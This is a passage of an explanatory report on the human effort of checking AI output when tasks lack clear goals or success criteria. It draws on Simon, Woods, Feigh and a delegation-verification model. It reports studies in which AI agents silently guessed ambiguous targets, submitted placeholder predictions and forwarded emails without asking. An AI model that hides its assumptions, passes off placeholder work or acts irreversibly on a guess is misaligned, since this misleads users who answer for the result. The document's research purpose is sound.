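# The human effort of checking AI output when the task is ill-defined

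## What it takes to check AI output, and what makes a task ill-defined

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, produce text, tables and programs in seconds. A person who plans to use the result and will have to answer for it needs longer to read it, check whether it is right, decide whether it is useful and work it into the job at hand. The verification burden is the time and mental effort this takes.

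Definitions of the checking burden vary slightly. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on knowledge work, treats it as a form of labor that includes workload, time, cognitive intensity and "articulation work", a sociological term for the coordinating and tidying that makes separate pieces of work fit together. Much of this labor is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace when the output turns out to be fine. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which discusses scientific research, points out that reading the original sources or reproducing a result takes time even if the AI's contribution was sound. The length of the output doesn't show how much effort checking it will take, since a short answer may rest on an assumption that needs days of investigation, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to check.

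### Checking, evaluating and integrating

A shop might ask an AI system to convert its price table from dollars to euros at a rate of 0.92. A company of sixty people might ask for advice on how to motivate its staff to work as a team, a problem that researchers have used as a business case in an experiment on AI assistance.

Checking means finding out whether the statements, steps or code in an output are correct. For the price table, this means multiplying by the exchange rate, so $40 must become €36.80, and a spreadsheet formula can recompute every row. The teamwork advice also contains claims to check. Suppose the system recommends a group bonus, cites a study in which such bonuses raised cooperation, and estimates the yearly cost. The manager can look up the study and recalculate the cost. That takes longer than checking the price table, but it is the same kind of work because each claim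 is either correct or incorrect.

Evaluating means judging whether an output, correct or not, serves its purpose. The shop's request was specific enough to nearly settle this, leaving perhaps only the question of whether €36.99 would look better in the window than €36.80. The company still has almost everything to decide. Even if the study is real and the sum is right, the bonus can be a bad idea in a firm whose salespeople live on individual commissions. The manager can't look this up in a reference work, and has to draw on knowledge of the staff and work out what better teamwork would look like in that office.

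Integrating the output means selecting what to use, revising it, and fitting it into the rest of the work. The shop pastes the new prices into its catalog and makes sure the order form matches. The manager might keep two recommendations out of five, rewrite them for their readers, and reconcile them with existing contracts. Each change can introduce a new mistake, so the manager has to check again.

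*Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (Frederickson, 2026) draws a similar line for the use of AI to classify, extract and compare published research. Confirming that the AI copied a study's figures accurately is verification in Frederickson's narrow sense, because the reviewer compares an output with a target that someone has already specified. But whether to include a borderline study depends on how much worse it would be to miss a relevant study than to let in an irrelevant one, and that depends on the review's purpose. Frederickson argues that human review does not resolve such cases until someone makes the decision rule explicit. The analysis is conceptual, and Frederickson did not time any reviewers, but it shows that evaluating can include choosing the standard as well as applying it, which the price table leaves out.

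*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, similarly separates uncertainties about correctness, fit and accountability in its theoretical background on AI output. A worker who has checked the facts must still decide whether the draft is good enough to reuse, whether to ask someone else, and whether to consult another source.

### From well-defined to ill-defined tasks

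Researchers who study problem solving have long examined the difference between the price table and the teamwork advice. Herbert Simon credited Walter Reitman's 1964 work with the first extensive discussion of "ill defined problems". In the analysis that grew out of that work, a problem has a starting state, a goal state and a set of operations that lead from one to the other, and its description can leave any of these incomplete. One of Reitman's cases was a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue.

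Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, complained that researchers had defined such problems only by what they lacked. Simon therefore listed what a fully "well structured" problem would have:

- a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
- a representation of the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might pass through or consider;
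- a representation of the moves from state to state, including moves that the solver may consider but may not make;
- a place in that representation for any knowledge the solver can acquire along the way;
- complete accuracy about how the outside world will respond, if the problem involves acting on it;
- all of this within a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions. Simon insisted that well-structured and ill-structured problems lie on a continuum with no real boundary, and that a problem's place on it depends partly on the solver's abilities. An architect designing an original house has no definite test for a good design at the start, and can't list all the materials and shapes that might come up or predict exactly how the finished building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.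 An architect who uses a standard plan has a much better-defined task, even if the client's request was worded the same way.

An ill-defined task lacks at least one of the three elements that matter most to someone checking the result: a settled goal, a known procedure, and a success criterion. The goal is open when, for example, the company has not decided what it wants from teamwork. A reviewer cannot check the work step by step without a known procedure, or test whether the result is good enough if there is no success criterion. The teamwork request lacks all three elements to some degree.

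Simon went further and argued that the world rarely presents people with well structured problems, and that people make problems well structured by preparing them for a solver. The price table, for example, is well structured only because someone fixed the exchange rate at 0.92. If the shop had asked only for "our prices in euros", someone would have had to choose a rate and a date, a rounding rule and a sales tax policy. If the request leaves those choices open, the AI system will make them, and the reviewer will have to find them in the output. An unclear request can therefore move work from specifying the task to checking the result.

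Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, apply the same distinction to conversations with chatbots. They contrast mathematics and code, which have established measures of success, with strategic business choices and career planning, where goals are ambiguous, several paths may work, and there is no correct answer to compare with. Their remedy is to score the user's side of the conversation by whether the user asks follow-up questions, brings in personal context and challenges suggestions. This score measures engagement, and they have not tested whether more engaged users get better results.

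### Ill-defined tasks and difficult tasks

A task can be hard or ill-defined without being both. Simon's example is proving a theorem in formal logic. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, and the solver may have to bring in ideas from outside the original statement of the problem, so the procedure is open. The criterion is clear, though, because a mechanical proof checker can confirm every step. An email declining a colleague's wedding invitation takes only three minutes to write, but there is no test for whether it is warm enough, and two sensible people may disagree about it.

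Chess falls between well-defined and ill-defined tasks. The best move is well defined in principle, but the game has far too many continuations for anyone to apply the definition. Programs maximize an approximate score instead, and a person checking a move can't rely on the definition either.

| Task | Hard to produce? | Goal | Procedure | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert prices at 0.92 | No | Stated | Stated | Stated |
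| Prove a deep theorem in formal logic | Yes | Stated | Open | Stated |
| Choose a chess move | Yes | Stated | Open | Stated in principle, out of reach in practice |
| Decline a wedding invitation by email | No | Roughly stated | Open | Open |
| Advise on motivating teamwork | Varies | Open | Open | Open |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a simple model of the human effort *H* that a task takes. It describes a task by its size *E*, its novelty (written *n* here), and its verifiability *v*, the degree to which a machine can check the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human effort needed to review each unit of work is *c*. For a routine bug fix, which is low in novelty and easy to test, *H* stays roughly constant however large the job is. For a standard report, which is routine but needs a human reader, *H* grows as *cE*. For a new algorithm that comes with a suite of tests, *H* is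 about *n*(1 − α*v*)*E*, where α is the rate at which the AI system can correct itself using the tests. *H* is highest, at about (*n* + *c*)*E*, for frontier research and product strategy, which combine high novelty with low verifiability.

The term *nE* is the effort of specifying what is wanted, and in this model it remains even when verifiability is perfect, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the right one would be. The formulas are assumptions about how effort grows, and nobody has fitted them to measurements of people at work. Verifiability here means that a machine can check the output automatically, which is narrower than having a clear criterion. A standard report scores low on it, though an experienced reader may know what a good one contains. With the teamwork advice, even an experienced reader has to decide what "good" means.

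*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* takes a different view, describing the burden as acute in healthcare but structurally lighter in software engineering, where automated tests do much of the verifying, and in creative work, early research ideas and exploratory analysis. A lighter burden is plausible for checking, since a list of slogans contains few facts and an error rarely hurts anybody. It is much less clear for evaluating, because having few facts to check doesn't help someone choose among forty slogans. Whether ill-defined work carries a lighter or heavier burden therefore depends partly on whether a researcher counts checking, evaluating or both.

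### The demands on the reader

Cognitive load theory describes the demands a task places on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The psychologist John Sweller developed it to explain why some teaching materials work better than others. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. A manager reading about group bonuses has to keep pay, fairness and the risk of free riding in mind together, however well the text explains them. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, as when the AI system buries the one assumption that matters in the sixth of eight smooth paragraphs. Germane load is the effort of building understanding. A manager who compares the proposed bonus with one that failed five years ago makes this effort, and will be better able to judge the next proposal.

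*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made materials in a university course, uses the theory to classify the work of screening AI output as extraneous load. It calls this work "judgement burden", defined as the expertise and effort that learners must supply to tell usable output from unusable output before they can learn from it. It also calls the burden regressive, because checking requires knowledge of the subject, which weaker students by definition lack, and time, which students with paid jobs have less of. The classification suits students, for whom screening gets in the way of learning, but it fits managers and engineers less well because checking whether advice is sound is a large part of their job.

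Readers also have to monitor their own thinking, including how far to trust their own judgment. Psychologists call this metacognition. The manager uses it when he or she finds a paragraph on bonuses convincing and then wonders whether a mistake in it would have stood out. Metacognition is worth separating from the act of checking. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a survey of university students, 91.6 percent endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. The students were describing themselves, so the results can't show how good their checks were. One student with little confidence in judging output went to authoritative sources for data and citations, which seems sensible for someone who knows their limits.

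### Costs in attention, time and motivation

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, wrote *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* for The Conversation in November 2026. She compares the user of generative AI to the supervisor of an intern who is very fast and polished, delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, and bears none of the consequences.

Feigh attributes the cognitive part of the burden to not knowing whether an error exists, where it might be, what form it might take, or when to stop looking. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones. Fluent writing makes checking harder because people tend to believe what is easy to read.

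Each error found adds time, because someone must correct it and then check the correction, which may reveal another error. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found when fixing it took more work. If that holds generally, reviewers may find errors and still leave them in the output.

Checking can also be less motivating than writing, because an hour of it may produce no new text and establish only that nothing was wrong. When a system is usually right, that time comes to feel wasted and people become less vigilant. Feigh draws on studies of several different technologies and cautions that they do not establish a universal verification "tax" on AI use.

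### Responsibility without authority

Feigh traces the underlying difficulty to an argument David Woods made in 1985 about expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis or a recommended decision. *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes how a typical one would work. The user gathers the data the machine requests, the machine produces a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user formally has the final word, but the machine has controlled the whole exchange and the user knows little about how it arrived at the answer.

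Woods called the danger in this arrangement a responsibility-authority double bind. The user remains responsible for the outcome but has lost practical authority over how the work proceeds. Woods expected some people in this position to reject whatever the machine produced, perhaps after finding grounds to call it unreliable. He expected others to stop overriding it, because the consequences for them would be too severe if an override turned out badly. Referring a problem to a human specialist normally causes neither reaction, because the specialist takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

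The obvious way to check a machine's answer is to solve the problem oneself and compare. Woods pointed out that the person then duplicates the machine's work, which loses most of the effort the machine was supposed to save. Woods also quoted an account of circuit designers whose software did the whole layout but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had placed the parts where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

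Today's chatbots are less rigid than the system Woods imagined. A user can ask for reasons, request another version or rewrite half the answer, and so rarely has to simply accept or reject it. But the user is still responsible for the result. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners described putting extra effort into verifying, questioning and justifying AI-generated work so they could vouch for it. One said AI had not eased the mental load at all and described going through results "line by line, I'm accountable for it".

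## Why unclear success criteria change the work of checking

Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit exactly once. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI systems will learn to do, calls this gap "asymmetry of verification". If every task had this gap, an AI system could produce the work and people would only have to do the quicker job of checking it. An unclear success criterion removes several of the conditions that create the gap.

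### When checking is cheaper than producing

Producing a solution usually means searching through many possibilities, while checking means looking at just one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models where no exact test exists, explains that anyone who can test solutions can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The extra work of finding a solution is therefore the search. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether some shortcut can always avoid that search. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the intuition that checking is easier comes partly from problems that already have a quick check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that stops after one step, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether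 it will ever stop.

Some tasks with a clear criterion are also slow to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that pulls one number out of a table in each of a million PDF files. Each file has one right answer, but confirming it means repeating the whole task of opening the file, finding the table and reading the number. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) adds that code may be easy to write, but showing that it has no security flaws can require a full audit.

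*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task. Four of them also matter to a human reviewer: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a test takes seconds, the same test can check many solutions at once, and its result closely tracks real quality. The shop's price table has all four. The teamwork advice has none of them, because without agreement on what good advice is, there is no agreed test to run, and a reviewer can only judge its quality approximately. Choosing outputs by such a judgment raises their expected quality, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but does not guarantee that any one of them is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) similarly argues that people can't verify complex scientific claims in parallel as readily as AI systems can generate plausible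 ones.

Many studies have found that AI models verify solutions more easily than they generate them. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), all of these studies compare writing a solution with checking it against a given standard. Someone has to supply that standard, and can do so before the checking starts. An answer key makes a mathematics competition quick to grade, and a thorough set of tests does the same for code. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) describes how the organizers of BOSC, a bioinformatics conference, used AI to prepare reviews of submitted software. The approach worked well largely because the organizers had already defined their review criteria and written a scoring rubric for each one, which most conferences don't do. The AI system could then check that links worked and license files matched.

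The manager who wants teamwork advice can prepare this way only to the extent that they can say in advance what good advice would contain.

### Choosing a standard and following the reasoning

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) compares reviewing AI output with reading a thermometer. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the reading is a temperature, but a reviewer has to work out what kind of statement each passage makes, because different kinds are judged by different standards. Facts have to be true and calculations correct. Inferences should be plausible, narratives coherent and opinions justified.

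The teamwork advice might mix several kinds of claim in one paragraph. The AI might report that group bonuses raised cooperation in a study, predict that the company's own staff would respond the same way, and add that fairness matters more than speed. The manager can look up the study, has to weigh the prediction against what is known about the staff, and may disagree about fairness. If all three sentences sound equally confident, the manager may mistake the prediction for a finding.

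Naito calls this sorting "triage" and separates it from judging the content and from responding to it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy tends to reduce the effort of judging, largely because reviewers who rarely find errors check less. Naito does not expect it to reduce triage, since a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement. Triage may be harder when readers don't know where a statement came from, because knowing the source helps them tell whether to expect a measurement or a speculation. This argument is theoretical, and Naito acknowledges that nobody has measured the size of that effect. Experienced readers may do much of the sorting without noticing. A well-defined request can make this sorting unnecessary, as with the price table, which contains only calculations.

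The reviewer also has to see how each conclusion follows. Feng and Liu (2026) discuss this problem in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* for scientists who delegate much of their work to AI agents. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct logic that the writer came to understand along the way. This takes more effort when the output is longer or its reasoning is deeper, since a reader who skips a step can miss an error that later steps build on. Feng and Liu expect tired or hurried researchers to skim and let through plausible-looking errors.

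Their article is a perspective piece with no measurements of reviewing time. The claim about the script is too strong as a general rule, because a reviewer with a good test suite can confirm much of what a script does without following every line. But testing requires a known correct result, which an ill-defined task often lacks. The effects of a group bonus, for example, may take a year to appear, and other changes in the company will make them hard to isolate. Until then, the manager can judge the recommendation only by the argument for it.

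### Knowing when to stop and what is missing

A reviewer checking the price table is finished after recomputing every price. Even a large search can have a stopping rule if someone has defined what counts as enough. In a systematic review, researchers try to find the studies that bear on a question, often using software so they don't have to read an entire collection. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) explains that most stopping rules aim for a target recall, meaning a chosen share of all the relevant documents. For reviews of medical tests, it proposes rules that instead let researchers stop when the evidence on a test's accuracy seems sufficient to answer their question. With either kind of rule, researchers can estimate whether they are done.

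The manager has no comparable way to judge how much checking the teamwork advice needs. Another hour of checking might uncover a bad assumption or nothing. Formal models of checking compare the effort of another check with the expected harm of a missed error, but when the goal is open-ended, the manager may not know what would count as harm.

People sometimes pause a review because they don't know who will be responsible for the work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked code reviewers what would make them stop and request more information about a pull request (a proposed change to a program). Their technical reasons were similar for human-written and AI-written changes, but 29.3 percent cited unclear ownership for AI-written changes, compared with 14.6 percent for human-written ones. Some reviewers also wanted benchmark results, confirmation that a human had checked the generated wording,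 or smaller pieces to review. These answers don't show how reviewers decide that they have checked enough.

Omissions make it harder to know when to stop checking, because the reader needs an independent idea of what a complete answer would contain to notice that something is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* distinguishes judging a given answer from listing every acceptable one, and describes how AI models leave acceptable answers out of their lists without indicating that the lists are incomplete.

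*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares how well an AI judge of clinical notes detects wrong statements and omissions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.811 at telling texts with a wrong statement from sound ones, and 0.575 for omissions. Telling it to check for completeness as well mainly made it flag more texts, including sound ones, without making it better at telling them apart. On a set of texts that contained wrong statements but no omissions, this instruction raised detection from 87.8 to 96.8 percent and false alarms from 52.8 to 72.9 percent.

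These results concern AI judges, and people may do better or worse. Clinicians who review AI-drafted discharge summaries also have to look for omissions, but they can at least compare the draft with the record of the visit. The manager has no such record, and will notice that the advice left out flexible hours only if they think of that option themselves.

### Silent assumptions

An unclear request leaves choices to the AI system, and these are harder to find when the system does not disclose them. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) studies this problem in data science, using fully specified prediction tasks from two existing benchmarks and an ambiguous version of each task.

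In 51 tasks, the researchers obscured which quantity the AI agent should predict. One original task asked for a prediction of the column "count" in bike-sharing data. They renamed that column "val_1", added an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked for a prediction of "value". In another 61 tasks, they left the target alone but removed the description of how predictions would be scored, so an agent might not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. People and AI models reviewed the edited tasks to confirm that each had at least two reasonable readings and that the difference between them mattered.

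When the target was ambiguous, the five agents tested predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of runs, even though the code ran and the submissions were valid. In at most 4 percent of runs, the agent flagged its choice in the final answer in a way that let a user override it.

The researchers also let the agents ask one question of fewer than fifty words before they began. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

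| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Score, clear task | Score, ambiguous task | Score, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

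The error rates in the first column are roughly what guessing would produce. An agent that always chose "val_1" would have been wrong in 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39 percent. It matters more to a reviewer that the agents almost never disclosed that they were guessing.

Removing the scoring rule led to silent failures in 16 to 62 percent of runs. Some agents optimized for a different objective, while others submitted something close to a placeholder, such as a copied baseline or the same prediction for every case. Asking a question helped here too, but the agents were poor at knowing when to ask. When instructions encouraged questions, they also asked about clear tasks, often about style. GPT-5.4 asked about none of the tasks with a missing scoring rule when instructions discouraged questions. Under the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on ambiguous targets, asking about 94 percent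 of them and none of the clear ones.

Stoisser and colleagues created these ambiguities deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary work. The agents also got their answers from an AI model that had the missing information and was always available, whereas most clients are less informed or less available.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office work with email, calendars and support tickets. The models had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. In 495 runs across 45 ambiguous tasks, the models acted before asking in 192 runs, or 38.8 percent. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contained two messages from Alice with that subject. Some models picked one and sent it without asking.

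The rate at which models acted too early ranged from 20 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Models acted too early in 76.1 percent of runs when the item belonged to a thread, a recurring series or a similar structure, compared with 10.6 percent when it stood largely on its own. Whether a request is ambiguous is partly a matter of judgment. Human annotators agreed that clarification was necessary in 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they examined.

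Newer models have appeared since both experiments, and neither included human reviewers, but they do show what a reviewer may have to find. Someone who receives the bike-sharing predictions can confirm that the code runs and the file has the right format without noticing that it predicts the wrong column. To discover this, the reviewer has to work out from the output which question the agent answered, then compare that question with an intention that nobody wrote down. In the case of the forwarded email, even a careful review comes too late because the email has already been sent.

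### Discovering the criteria while reading

Asking users what they want works only if they already know. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards change as they grade AI output. They observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks for language model output. The sample task was to extract named entities, such as companies and people, from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for the automatic checks to enforce.

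The participants' criteria changed in two ways, even though the task sounds well defined. Some people wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others listed "Nike", and had to reconsider the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

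Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria. Several participants had to go back and change earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad.

A reviewer who discovers a new requirement at the thirtieth output may have to reread the first twenty-nine, which is work that a well-defined task does not add. A study of nine people trying one tool can't establish how often this happens, and the researchers did not measure how much time it took. It is also unclear whether the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule had learned what they wanted or had lowered their standard to match the model's output.

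The idea has influenced later tools. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a system for scoring with language models, criticizes several earlier interfaces for requiring users to state their criteria before they have seen enough outputs to know what those criteria are.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested the stability of judgment more directly. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both rounds without telling the participants. That idea's overall rating rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less steady. The reliability coefficient was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the rounds, and a single person's rating had to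 move by about 4.4 points before it could confidently be called a real change.

The weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. This suggests that people can have stable priorities and still apply them inconsistently. The study only partly tests criteria drift, because the researchers supplied all eight qualities and participants could not add their own. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first-round ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

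### Problems with automatic scores

Automatic scoring can save people from reading every output, but somebody still has to decide what to score. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) examines benchmarks for tasks whose success depends on interpretation or implicit preference. One of these benchmarks, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and keywords. Zhou and Shbita found that an imaginary model that answers every request with "AAA" scores 17.55, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, an early language model. One IFEval task asks for a story that uses the letter "i" no more than twice, but the scoring program checks only the letter count, so an answer with no story in it can pass.

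A high score from a capable model may still be informative, since "AAA" scores far below the maximum. But the example shows how a checkable condition can replace the real purpose, as it does when a manager checks only the length and citations of the teamwork advice.

Other benchmarks use an AI judge to assess the content. On one of them, the same judge's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2 percent between runs, and switching between the English and Chinese versions changed scores by 2 to 4 percent. Rephrasing or reordering the instructions had a much larger effect on IFEval, where other researchers found that scores could drop by as much as 61.8 percent.

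Zhou and Shbita also object to combining several qualities into one score. When models turned written descriptions into diagrams, adding examples to the prompt raised one model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 but lowered its combined score. They recommend scoring each quality separately, using fixed rules to check matters such as syntax and using AI judges only for narrow questions that rules can't settle. A reviewer can then see where an output is weak, but someone still has to decide whether better logic is worth a less complete diagram.

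### When an open task is cheap to check

Some open tasks take almost no effort to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that evaluating is easier than generating, and that the gap is even wider in creative work because a creative product must be both good and new. The maker has to search beyond familiar solutions without losing quality, while the evaluator only has to judge the result. Someone who asks for a watercolor of a harbor can reject a bad one at a glance. Someone brainstorming slogans can pick one promising option out of forty and ignore the rest, including any mistakes in them. *LLM's Verification Problem* excludes artistic tasks from the verification problem because they have no objective standard.

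The reviewer can also avoid difficult decisions by sending work back. If a paragraph may be wrong or may just be unclear, asking for a simpler version is often quicker than working out which it is. AI systems make this easy because a new version takes so little time and effort to get.

The argument about creative work is informal and more convincing for quality than for novelty. A reader can quickly tell whether a slogan is catchy, but has to search to find out whether a competitor already uses it. Readers also have to notice that something is wrong before they can send work back, and they fail to when the output hides an assumption or leaves something out.

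An open task is easy to check when many answers would do, the person checking can see the qualities that matter, and nobody else has to be satisfied. Checking takes more effort when the answer has to be complete or depends on facts and choices that the person checking can't see. A watercolor of a harbor for a birthday card needs only a glance, but if a ferry company prints the same picture in a leaflet to show passengers where to board, someone has to compare it with the real harbor.

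## Models of how much checking a person will choose to do

A reviewer who expects a check to be slow or inconclusive has a reason to skip it, even if they know the output may be wrong. Several researchers have modeled the choice of how much to check as a trade-off between the effort of checking and the benefit of catching an error.

### Doing the work, checking it or trusting the AI

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has one task and an AI system that can attempt it. The worker chooses the probability of delegating the task to the AI system, *d*, and the effort to put into checking the result, *s*, both between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error discards the output and does the task from scratch.

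The chance of finding an error, if there is one, depends on effort through a detection function, φ(*s*). A worker who makes no effort finds nothing, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the last because the obvious errors come to light first. The paper's main example uses

φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*)

where α is the worker's "verification reliability", meaning their ability to find errors with a given amount of effort.

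Let *w* be the probability that the worker succeeds alone and *a* the probability that the AI system does. The overall probability of success is

(1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *w*

The three terms cover tasks the worker does alone, tasks the AI system gets right, and tasks where the worker catches an AI error and redoes the work correctly.

Costs add up in a similar way. If the task costs the worker *C* to do, checking costs *v*(*s*), and running the AI system costs nothing, the expected cost is

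(1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × [*v*(*s*) + (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *C*]

The worker gains *b* from success and loses *l* from failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth *b* + *l*. Catching an error only gives the worker a chance of doing that, and it costs them another *C* to redo the task. The net gain from checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is therefore

(1 − *a*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *C*] × φ(*s*) − *v*(*s*)

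A rational worker finds the effort that maximizes this surplus, then compares delegating at that effort with doing the task alone.

### A worked example

By default, the paper sets the benefit at 8, the loss at 6, the checking cost at *s*, and the probability of success at 0.65 for the AI system and 0.75 for the worker. The cost of doing the task depends on the worker's efficiency and is 2.5 for someone in the middle of the scale. The benefit, loss and costs have no particular unit.

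Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to this worker. The AI system is wrong 35 percent of the time, so the surplus is 2.8φ(*s*) − *s*. It is largest at *s* = √(1.4/α) − 1/(2α), or at zero effort if that expression is negative.

The table shows the results at several levels of reliability. The employer's payoff uses the paper's values of 14 for a success and −12 for a failure, and counts only 30% of the worker's costs.

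| Reviewer's reliability (α) | Best effort | Errors caught | Success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.47 | 0.66 | 38% | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Below 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| No AI | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |

A worker with a reliability (α) of 1 does better with the AI system than without it. At 0.25, success falls below the 75 percent that the worker would reach alone, but the worker still prefers to delegate because it saves so much effort. Below about 0.18, the worker stops checking altogether, because the first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α and so returns 2.8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit of effort, which is a loss if α is less than 1/5.6.

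This worker has no bias and knows exactly how often the AI system fails. The errors get through because the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

The paper does not discuss unclear success criteria, so treating an unclear criterion as a lower α is an added assumption, though a natural one. A little effort exposes most errors in the price table but may reveal very little about the teamwork advice. If that difference works like a drop in α from 1 to 0.25, the manager would put in about half the effort and catch about a quarter as many errors.

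An unclear criterion might also change other numbers in the example, such as the worker's loss when advice fails. If nobody can show that the advice failed, the worker may lose nothing. With the loss set to zero, the worker stops checking at any reliability below 0.41, and success falls from 80 to 74 percent even at a reliability of 1.

### Why small differences can produce sudden changes

For any fixed amount of checking effort, the worker's payoff in this model is linear in *d*. The worker does best by delegating everything if the payoff rises with *d* and nothing if it falls, so a tiny change that reverses the slope moves the worker from one extreme to the other.

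Checking is never worthwhile for a person with a reliability of 0.1. If doing the task takes an effort of 1.3, they do it themselves and succeed 75 percent of the time. If it takes 1.5, they give it to the system and don't check the output, and success falls to 65 percent. They switch at 1.4, where the effort saved equals the expected loss from using a less accurate system.

A better AI system can have the same effect. A worker with a reliability of 0.1 and a task cost of 1 will work alone if the AI system succeeds 65 percent of the time. If the AI system succeeds 70 percent of the time, the worker delegates without checking, and the overall success rate drops from 75 to 70 percent.

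Better checking skills can also lead someone to delegate. At a task cost of 1, a worker does the job alone until their reliability reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.75. At that point, success dips from 75 to 74 percent. It recovers if reliability keeps rising, but a little training could produce worse results than none.

In the worked example, where the task cost is 2.5, the worker always delegates, and effort falls smoothly to zero as reliability drops. Huang and colleagues found that effort can also jump between zero and a substantial amount if the first few minutes of checking reveal very little. This may be common with ill-defined work, because a reviewer often has to understand the whole output before finding anything wrong with it.

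The jumps arise partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty term that rises with the square of *d*, some workers delegated only part of their work. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also made the boundaries less sharp. A manager watching a whole office would probably see a gradual shift, even if each person switched abruptly on each type of task.

### Experiments with mazes

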